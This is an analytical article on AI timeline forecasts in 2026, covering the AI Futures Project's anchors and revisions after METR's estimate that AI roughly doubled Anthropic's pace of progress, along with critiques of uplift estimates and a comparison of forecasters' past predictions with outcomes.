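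Suppose the threshold is $1 trillion in annual revenue, a figure invented for illustration. According to Wiblin, Anthropic was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year in May, so its revenue would have to grow 21-fold. That corresponds to a gain of 20 ECI points and would take 16 months if revenue kept growing tenfold a year. The project expected growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. At sixfold, reaching $1 trillion would take between 20 and 21 months, and reaching $2 trillion would take almost five months more.

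Growth has already slowed further than that. Between May and the third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was running at $67 billion a year, it grew at a rate of roughly fourfold a year, somewhat below the bottom of the project's range. A forecaster who relied on revenue growth alone would have to move their AC forecast to a later date, while the evidence on coding speed supported an earlier one.

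Revenue can also grow for reasons unrelated to capability, such as higher profit margins. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. A company that spends $100 on serving customers takes in $161 at a 38% margin and $333 at a 70% margin. The higher margin alone could therefore have doubled revenue, which the fitted function would convert to nearly five ECI points, or almost four months of progress. Some of the increase in margin may still reflect capability, since customers pay more for a better model.

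Readers of the August post trusted revenue least of the three anchors. One reader argued that much of it came from trial projects and from computing deals financed by suppliers, so it could keep rising even if capability didn't improve. Another argued that if several companies have equally good models, competition can hold down revenue however capable the models become. The project still had reasons to include revenue, since companies report it and nobody has to design a harder test when it grows.

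### Three forecasts from the same anchors

Each author weighted the three anchors, and the model combined them into one distribution. The authors gave uplift the most weight, because the level that corresponds to an AC is clearer and the trend is closer to exponential. The reader who looked up Kokotajlo's results quoted his weight for uplift as 49.9%. These were the final forecasts for the AC:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
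|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

From August, all the project's forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, although some of the authors had been assuming no such slowdown. A reader who expects a serious slowdown would therefore put every date later.

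Kokotajlo subtracted a month for the *AI 2027* grading and narrowed the range slightly because the anchors agreed, but otherwise largely accepted the model's output. Lifland again moved his forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, though by less than in 2025, since the new model had been tested more. A mistake had just been found in the old code that made its dates too early. The code assumed that AI was not yet speeding up research, so it underestimated how much effective compute had produced the recent gains in time horizon. It then applied that relationship to a future in which AI was helping with research.

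Halstead was publishing his own forecast for the first time. The model gave him a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he lowered these to 60% and 80% because he worried that AI might write code very well but remain too untrustworthy or careless in its reasoning to work without people. The uplift trend could then slow before it reached the AC. He also had reasons to expect an AC earlier. He expected more investment in data centers than he had when the project last updated its compute inputs in December, and early results from P-Zero Research, a new evaluation group, suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on verifiable tasks.

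The still-unpublished P-Zero results changed some of the inputs for the stages after the AC. On the model's scale for how fast AI's research taste improves, Lifland raised his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3, Halstead set his at 2.69, and Kokotajlo left his at 3. METR's November finding that no model could design a useful evaluation is a reason to treat these estimates with caution, because taste on verifiable tasks may not carry over to work that only an expert can judge.

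Lifland and Halstead's inputs for uplift also led to later dates than Kokotajlo's. With Kokotajlo's inputs of 2x and 20x, the simple formula would need a doubling time of almost seven months to reach Halstead's final median and more than nine and a half months to reach Lifland's. Part of each gap comes from their adjustments and the other anchors. Although the authors had seen the same surveys and studies, their medians were up to 26 months apart.

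### Whether agreement among the anchors is evidence

Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors "gave basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied, and the model then calculated the dates. He also noted that the *AI 2027* grading gave similar dates. He took this agreement as some reason for more confidence.

How much confidence it adds depends on whether the methods are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each method's date has a typical error (a standard deviation) of *σ* and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The typical error of the average is

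$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+2r}{3}}$$

If *σ* is 12 months and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging reduces the typical error to about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error is still more than 11 months.

The dates from the three anchors are probably highly correlated, because all three use the same forecasts of compute and staff and the same equations for how AI speeds up research. If data center construction stalls or training data runs short, all the dates will be too early. Each anchor also requires a guess about conditions when an AC arrives: how long a task it can do, how much faster the engineers are, and how much revenue the company earns. Someone who already expects an AC around 2028 is likely to guess the revenue they expect for 2028. The authors tried not to look at the results before choosing their inputs, but admitted that they might still have favored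 their existing views without noticing. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

The grading isn't an independent check either, because its metrics include time horizons, uplift and revenue, and the people who wrote the scenario also chose the anchors' inputs.

The agreement between Kokotajlo's anchors shows that his beliefs about horizons, engineers and revenue are consistent. If one anchor had given 2027 and another 2035, he would have learned that at least one of his guesses was badly wrong. So he was right to treat the agreement as some evidence, and his small adjustment was about the right size. Better evidence would come from having people with different views choose the inputs for each anchor separately, or from measuring uplift instead of guessing it.

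Within three months, METR's study of Anthropic provided new evidence on uplift. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a later milestone than the AC, would arrive by the end of 2028. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive during 2027. If they are right, the date that Kokotajlo's three anchors all gave was too late.

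## The November 2026 revision after METR's study of Anthropic

In August the AI Futures Project had to guess how much AI was already speeding up research. On 5 November METR published an estimate from its study of Anthropic that was far higher than was likely under the project's model.

### What METR measured

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models or to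 Anthropic's systems.

The main measurement was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method affects the estimate at least as much as statistical noise does. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

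The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration comes from a faulty baseline, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the scores of newer internal models rule out that reading. Adding those scores raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in Anthropic's published report on a recent Haiku model.

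METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Cotra points out that the redactions include the reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration to AI. METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader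 who saw all of it might still disagree.

METR's record gives some reason to trust its judgment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion about automated research, although METR agreed that the risk was very low. METR criticized the size and wording of Anthropic's staff survey and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

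METR's staff also seem unusually skeptical about AI's benefits. In a survey by METR (2026) of how much AI changed the value of people's work, they gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects this was because they had in mind its earlier findings that people overestimate such gains. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. A large estimate from skeptics is better evidence than one from enthusiasts, but it is still a judgment about data that outsiders can't see.

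### Anthropic's own threshold

The threshold for dramatic acceleration that Anthropic mentioned in its share filing comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing the risks of its models. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubled pace that is plausibly due to AI.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading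 indicators in the private report.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, interprets the November assessment as showing that Anthropic has now crossed that threshold.

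The AECI alone cannot show whether the factor is above or below 2, because the confidence interval for its growth extends well above and below 2. For a forecaster, which side of 2 the number falls on matters much less than its size. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both 1.2 and 1.97, but those figures imply very different timelines. A published central estimate would have helped outside forecasters in August more than a statement about the threshold did.

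### How the acceleration becomes 1.7x

The AI Futures Project wanted to know how much of the faster pace came from AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that METR's figures imply an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.7x. The sum is short. Progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72:

$$1+0.8\times(1.9-1)=1.72$$

If AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects, the result is 1.9 to the power 0.8, or 1.67, which also rounds to 1.7. As the table shows, METR's estimate of the total pace affects the result much more than whether the effects multiply.

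| Estimate of the total pace | AI-driven acceleration if AI causes 80% of the gain |
|---|---|
| 1.3x, toward the low end of what METR would expect | 1.24x |
| 1.4x, with all developers' models | 1.32x |
| 1.9x, METR's main AECI estimate | 1.72x |
| 3x, toward the high end of what METR would expect | 2.6x |

Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz. The all-developer estimate would have put the result just above his range, which is little reason for a large revision. The case for one therefore depends on treating Anthropic's own trend as the better guide.

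The 1.7x is different from Greenblatt's estimate in August that AI was speeding up research labor by 1.7x. Speeding up labor by that much speeds up overall progress by much less. As a rough guide, if the rate of software progress grows with the square root of labor, a 1.7x labor speedup makes software progress 1.3x as fast. If software also improves fivefold a year while training compute grows 2.6-fold, as Kwa assumed in February, overall progress is only about 1.2x as fast.

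### Cotra's calculation of labor uplift

Cotra worked in the other direction, asking how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress.

The first step separates software from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra growth. When *g*<sub>S</sub> is the normal growth rate of software efficiency and *g*<sub>C</sub> that of training compute, software progress has to speed up by

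$$\frac{2(g_S+g_C)-g_C}{g_S}=2+\frac{g_C}{g_S}$$

The factor is 3 if software and compute normally contribute equally, and 2.5 if software contributes two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step goes from software progress to labor. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally:

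$$\text{software progress}\propto \text{labor}^{1/2}\times\text{experiment compute}^{1/2}$$

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, effective labor has to be multiplied by the square of the speedup, so making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labor.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A faster pace uses up the easier improvements sooner, and the remaining ones take more work. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and compute made up for this. The human staff is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may have reached about 10x after several months, though it could be substantially higher or lower.

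The AI Futures Model gives a similar result. With Lifland's December value for how quickly software gains become harder (*β* = 0.315), and assuming that software normally improves fivefold a year, the range of 4 to 9 becomes roughly 7 to 25 after six months at the faster pace. Cotra's 10x is therefore not extreme given her assumptions, which deserve more scrutiny than the arithmetic.

A 10x uplift in this sense would help much more than hiring ten times as many people, who would duplicate work and have to coordinate. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt calls this kind of uplift serial labor acceleration. At 4x, AI helps as much as giving every technical employee four working hours for each real one, with no loss of energy. The extra time applies to meetings and thinking as well as coding. At 10x, a researcher does ten days of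 work in one.

If this figure is right, the August forecast for the Automated Coder (AC) was too late by its own assumptions. Kokotajlo put the AC at a coding uplift of 20x and expected the gain (the uplift minus one) to double every five months. Starting from 10x, the gain has to grow from 9 to 19, which takes a little over five months and puts the AC in April 2027. Coding uplift is probably higher than the uplift to researchers as a whole, which would make the date even earlier.

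### Whether researchers are really ten times as fast

Cotra noted that her figure was close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in October. According to Tadepalli, that number comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which people chose an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli also suspects that asking for a multiple invites high answers, since few people who choose 12x would say they had become 1,100% more productive.

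Other evidence from earlier in 2026 suggested smaller gains. In METR's survey, respondents estimated that AI doubled the value of their work in March 2026 and forecast a 2.5-fold increase from AI a year later. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that the uplift to individual Anthropic researchers was plausibly above 2x, because contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Anthropic had published the eightfold figure with a warning that it almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. These figures make a small uplift hard to believe, but they don't establish anything close to 10x.

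Tadepalli tested the high figures by working out what a company should be willing to give up to keep its AI. He used 7x, which he had earlier found could explain an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.6x. At 7x, he concluded, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. This is consistent with the common assumption that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, under which a staff working 7 times as fast matches one 49 times as large working at normal speed. Greenblatt's model, which gives labor an exponent of 0.55 and research compute one of 0.45, implies that Anthropic should also prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its best AI.

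Tadepalli expects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades. If Cotra's 10x figure were right, Anthropic should be willing to lose 99% of its researchers, which would mean it was close to parity in Greenblatt's sense. Anyone who thinks parity is still years away therefore has reason to doubt the 10x figure.

OpenAI has asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model about a year old. The same assumptions convert these answers into a labor uplift of about 1.3x:

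$$0.6^{-0.5}\approx1.29,\qquad 0.7^{-0.45/0.55}\approx1.34$$

Tadepalli calculates that an uplift of this size speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%, although he thinks the true figure is somewhat higher. The comparison isn't quite fair to the higher estimates, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the OpenAI figure leaves out whatever uplift it provided. But METR measured an acceleration since October 2025, and most of that period came after GPT-5.2. If AI had helped OpenAI as much over the past year as Cotra thinks it helped Anthropic, OpenAI's researchers should have named a much higher price.

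### More compute for experiments

METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but the compute researchers use for experiments could still have contributed. Cotra assumed experiment compute had stayed on trend. If it grew faster, a much smaller AI speedup of researchers could explain the acceleration. Tadepalli calculates from Greenblatt's model that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI's help does not change. That would account for about a quarter of the acceleration METR measured.

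He also argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to add compute, because each extra chip is worth more when researchers can write and run experiments faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's model to work out how much compute a company should add. In that model, a company whose researchers become *K* times as productive should also give them *K* times as much compute, if the cost of each additional chip stays the same. Labor then accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in these proportions attributes 44% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

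With 44% instead of 80%, the AI-driven acceleration falls from 1.72x to 1.40x. The effect on Cotra's calculation is even larger. If experiment compute rises in proportion to labor, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 2 to 3 times as much labor and compute, instead of 4 to 9 times as much labor. The requirement would still rise over time as ideas get harder to find.

Additional compute probably becomes more expensive, because Anthropic has to buy chips or take them from training and serving customers. As the cost rises, Anthropic has reason to add less compute, which increases AI's share of the speedup. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share of the combined contribution reaches 80% only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rises about 2.5-fold each time compute doubles. Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute to its researchers. For that delay to bring AI's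 share to 80%, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year.

This is a strong objection to the 80%, but Tadepalli inferred how Anthropic allocated its compute by assuming it acted rationally. METR had access to internal data and may have known the actual allocation. One of the researchers it interviewed said that code was no longer a bottleneck, but ideas and compute still were. That supports Tadepalli's view that experiments consume much of what AI adds, but outsiders can't work out from it how much extra compute Anthropic supplied.

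If Anthropic moved chips to its researchers because AI had made those researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. The difference between this indirect effect and AI's direct effect still matters for a forecast, because a company can keep getting gains from better AI but can shift chips from customers to researchers only until the customers' share runs low.

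### Filtering the model

Lifland and colleagues accepted METR's central figures and asked what their model implied if AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. Under their August forecasts, a speedup of at least 1.7x by that month was very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, gave it less than a 4% chance.

The forecasters kept the model's equations and the ranges of its settings the same, but used only the simulation runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median arrival date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027, three months after they published the revision.

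They then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May 2026, which made the dates later. A rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than the rise in a typical run that meets the first condition, so runs that meet both take longer to reach SAR. The forecast is therefore sensitive to the estimate of the May speedup, which METR's November study did not directly measure.

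In the median run that passed the first filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's other tests, in which AI failed to design any useful evaluations. Taste has a large effect in the model, while compute soon limits the gains from faster coding, so filtering for rapid progress favors runs with good taste. If the acceleration came from a huge volume of coding and experiments, the filter selects runs that match the speed for the wrong reason. Those runs would reach SAR too early, since SAR requires excellent taste.

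The authors considered both different settings and changes to the model's structure to explain what had gone wrong. They described the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerned how much AI helps with coding as it approaches the AC. This would matter because the August forecasts had relied on estimates of how much AI coding helped long before it could replace the engineers.

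Filtering cannot by itself show whether the settings or the equations were wrong. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident in a model that gives an observation a 4% chance, and 20% confident in an alternative that gives it a 30% chance. After the observation, confidence in the model should fall to about 35%:

$$\frac{0.8\times0.04}{0.8\times0.04+0.2\times0.3}\approx0.35$$

The alternative in this example is invented, but forecasters should always give some probability to explanations outside the model. A forecaster who relies on a filtered forecast keeps full confidence in the model's equations and assumes that the world is one of its rare fast cases.

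The observation is uncertain too. In August, a forecaster might have expected an AI-driven acceleration of 1.25x by November, with a 4% chance of at least 1.7x. If METR's range of 1.3x to 3x for total progress covers 80% of the possibilities, weighting the two estimates by their uncertainty gives an acceleration of about 1.4x. Filtering at 1.7x therefore gives the August view too little influence on the size of the speedup, though it keeps that view's equations for everything that follows. A forecaster could reasonably give METR more weight because it saw the redacted evidence, but the justification would be trust in METR, not the filtering method.

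### Simpler extrapolations

The authors compared the filtered model with several simpler methods, which gave later dates.

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for 1.7x in November | February 2027 |
| Linear growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
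| Tom Davidson's toy model | During 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

The taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It continues the recent rate of progress in a straight line, without the model's assumption that automation will speed progress up further. Its earlier date uses single values for the settings, and its later date allows for uncertainty in them. The authors also used the filtered runs to help choose plausible settings, so the extrapolation's dates are not independent of the model's.

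The second method uses the factor by which each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) multiplies the uplift to software research. That factor has been increasing, and the method extends the increase in a straight line. If the staff polls are accurate, the forecast is December 2027. If AI contributed almost nothing until a year ago, the forecast is July 2027, because the same speedup must then have grown faster.

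Anthropic's chart shows what share of its research tasks AI can do at different levels of independence. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This method tracks SAR more closely than a benchmark score does, but it depends on how Anthropic classifies its tasks. The last tasks could also take much longer to automate than earlier ones, particularly if they require judgment.

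Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if there is a software-only singularity, in which better AI software leads to still better software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips. The model can't be used to judge whether that will happen. The method based on self-reported uplift gives the latest date, even though the reported uplift may be too high. This method assumes exponential growth, which the forecasters think may be too slow, and it leaves out any further speedup from automation.

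Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, and several use its staff's judgments about their own work. The methods agree on roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028, which is useful evidence that a short timeline doesn't depend on the February date. Their agreement is weaker evidence that Anthropic's acceleration will continue, because a mistake about what is happening at the company would affect most of the methods.

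### The new forecasts

After considering these results and other evidence, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. For both forecasts, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. METR's assessment was the largest single influence on their views. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

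This was a larger change for Lifland than for Kokotajlo, who had given even odds of SAR by the end of 2028. In August, Lifland's median for the AC, an easier milestone, was January 2030. He now expected AI to take over research more than two years before the date he had given for automated coding.

The TED-AI forecast also assumes that a company with SAR can soon extend its abilities to almost every other kind of mental work. METR did not study that step. Tadepalli points out that people who already expected a long delay between SAR and TED-AI therefore have no reason to shorten their estimate because of METR's findings.

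Tadepalli also doubts that AI uplift now determines which companies lead. Google DeepMind had seemed to be falling behind, but its Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon, closed much of the gap in public performance. He thinks Google's results on automated research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If Anthropic's internal AI were giving it a decisive advantage, a company with weaker internal models should have found it harder to catch up.

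This is reasonable evidence against an unbeatable lead, but weaker evidence against the SAR date. Google may have advanced by using more compute, and outsiders don't know how far apart the companies' unreleased models are. SAR also only has to arrive at one company. The all-developer estimate of 1.4 is a more direct reason for caution, because it raises doubts about the acceleration at Anthropic itself.

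Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but thought it was too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would find it surprising but not shocking if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people had started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility.

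He also thought forecasters should not have needed METR to see that progress had sped up. About six weeks before he responded to the assessment, Anthropic had published an estimated speedup of at least 1.5x in its report on Claude Opus 5.5. Forecasters had some reason to discount a company's account of its own progress, especially after METR had found fault with Anthropic's earlier evidence. But the estimate was already above the range Mowshowitz attributes to Greenblatt, so a forecaster who gave it even moderate weight could have begun revising in September.

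## How other forecasters' predictions compared with events

METR's finding surprised even forecasters who already expected fast progress, and most other people had expected much less. Twelve days before METR published it, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events. Superforecasters, people known for their accuracy on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who assumed that what the leaders predicted within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

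That rule is too imprecise to predict when distant events will happen. It turns Anthropic's March 2025 forecast that powerful AI would arrive in about two years into a range from 2027 to 2031.

Todd compares median forecasts with results, and for his own forecasts he also checks whether the result fell inside the range he gave. He made several of his forecasts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey he joined in August 2025.

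| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
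| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Scoring these forecasts in October favors Todd's conclusion. The best score on a benchmark can rise but never fall, so a December forecast can already be proved too low but not yet too high. This hardly matters for the two benchmark misses, which are large. It matters more for a general claim that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress, to which there are exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes one, the AI Digest survey, whose respondents predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified.

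### Revenue

The $100 billion figure needs checking because OpenAI's revenue was lower than the press had reported. In October 2026, Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* corrected a widely quoted September figure from $70 billion to about $50 billion. The higher figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion in September, so the two companies' combined annualized revenue was about $115 billion, well above the superforecasters' $90 billion with three months left in the year.

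It is less certain that revenue had passed the forecast by July. Anthropic's rate was $47 billion in May, so it was probably about $55 billion in July, which leaves about $45 billion of Todd's total for OpenAI. If OpenAI's July figure was inflated by as much as its September figure, its true rate was about $32 billion and the total was $87 billion. The correction could therefore move the date when revenue passed the forecast from July to August, but the forecast was still too low. Even if Anthropic also left out some of its partner sales, its September figure would have to fall by more than 38% to bring the total below $90 billion.

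Other revenue forecasts look too high. Todd's median forecast for all the leading AI companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026. He accepts that this may prove too optimistic, though revenue was within his range. In July, Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for over $200 billion by then. Reaching that from $115 billion in September would take growth of about 74% in under four months. The superforecasters underestimated a fast trend, while Wiblin's figure extrapolated from a few months of exceptionally steep growth.

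### FrontierMath and unsolved problems

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most people's, but AI had already passed it by the end of 2025, when the best score was 40%. He had also predicted 97% in 2030. To see how early the 94% came, it helps to convert scores to log odds, because going from 90% to 95% on a test is a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%:

$$\text{log odds}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

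On this log-odds scale, Todd's forecasts of 32% and 97% are −0.75 and 3.48, a rise of about 1.06 a year if both refer to the end of the year. At that rate, AI would have reached 94% (2.75) in spring 2030, about three and a half years later than it did. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, the score rose about four times as fast as his forecasts implied.

Todd gives two reasons for his error. He didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, so he read low scores as slow progress. And in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra did much the same in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 hours to allow for the faster recent trend, with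 an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In November, METR estimated the best models' time horizon at about a working week, close to her 80th percentile, although it had changed its tasks by then.

Forecasts about unsolved mathematics were worse. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027 because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Many people expect the same gap to delay automated research. It did not appear in mathematics, which is some evidence against a long delay.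 But mathematics is a favorable case for AI because a computer can check a proof, and a choice of research direction is harder to check.

### The expert and superforecaster panels

The organization that runs LEAP had seen the same error before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By the time of the report, 38 had known answers. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to what actually happened in AI:

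| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the formula.

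LEAP began in 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 339 experts and found that nearly all the forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting. LEAP uses "expert" broadly. Of the 277 who answered its *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and 157 were economists or staff at policy think tanks. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 4% a year. The apparent solution came about a year after the survey.

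In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compared AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly. He used the comparison to explain a low forecast for a technology that needs approval city by city. The need for such approval is a good reason to expect slow adoption, but new models don't need a regulator's approval to score higher on benchmarks, and AI companies face few regulatory barriers to using their own models for research.

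*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend before the recent speedup. A doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours, close to Todd's figure of 6 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

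The same experts gave a 50% chance of an 8-hour horizon by 2030, and the superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.2 more doublings, so the experts' medians imply that each doubling after 2026 would take more than two years. With a doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached 8 hours during 2027. Medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly, but a sudden slowdown this large needs an explanation.

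For AGI, the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI had to do so on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. This headline date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. Including that chance moves the date of even odds to roughly 2057.

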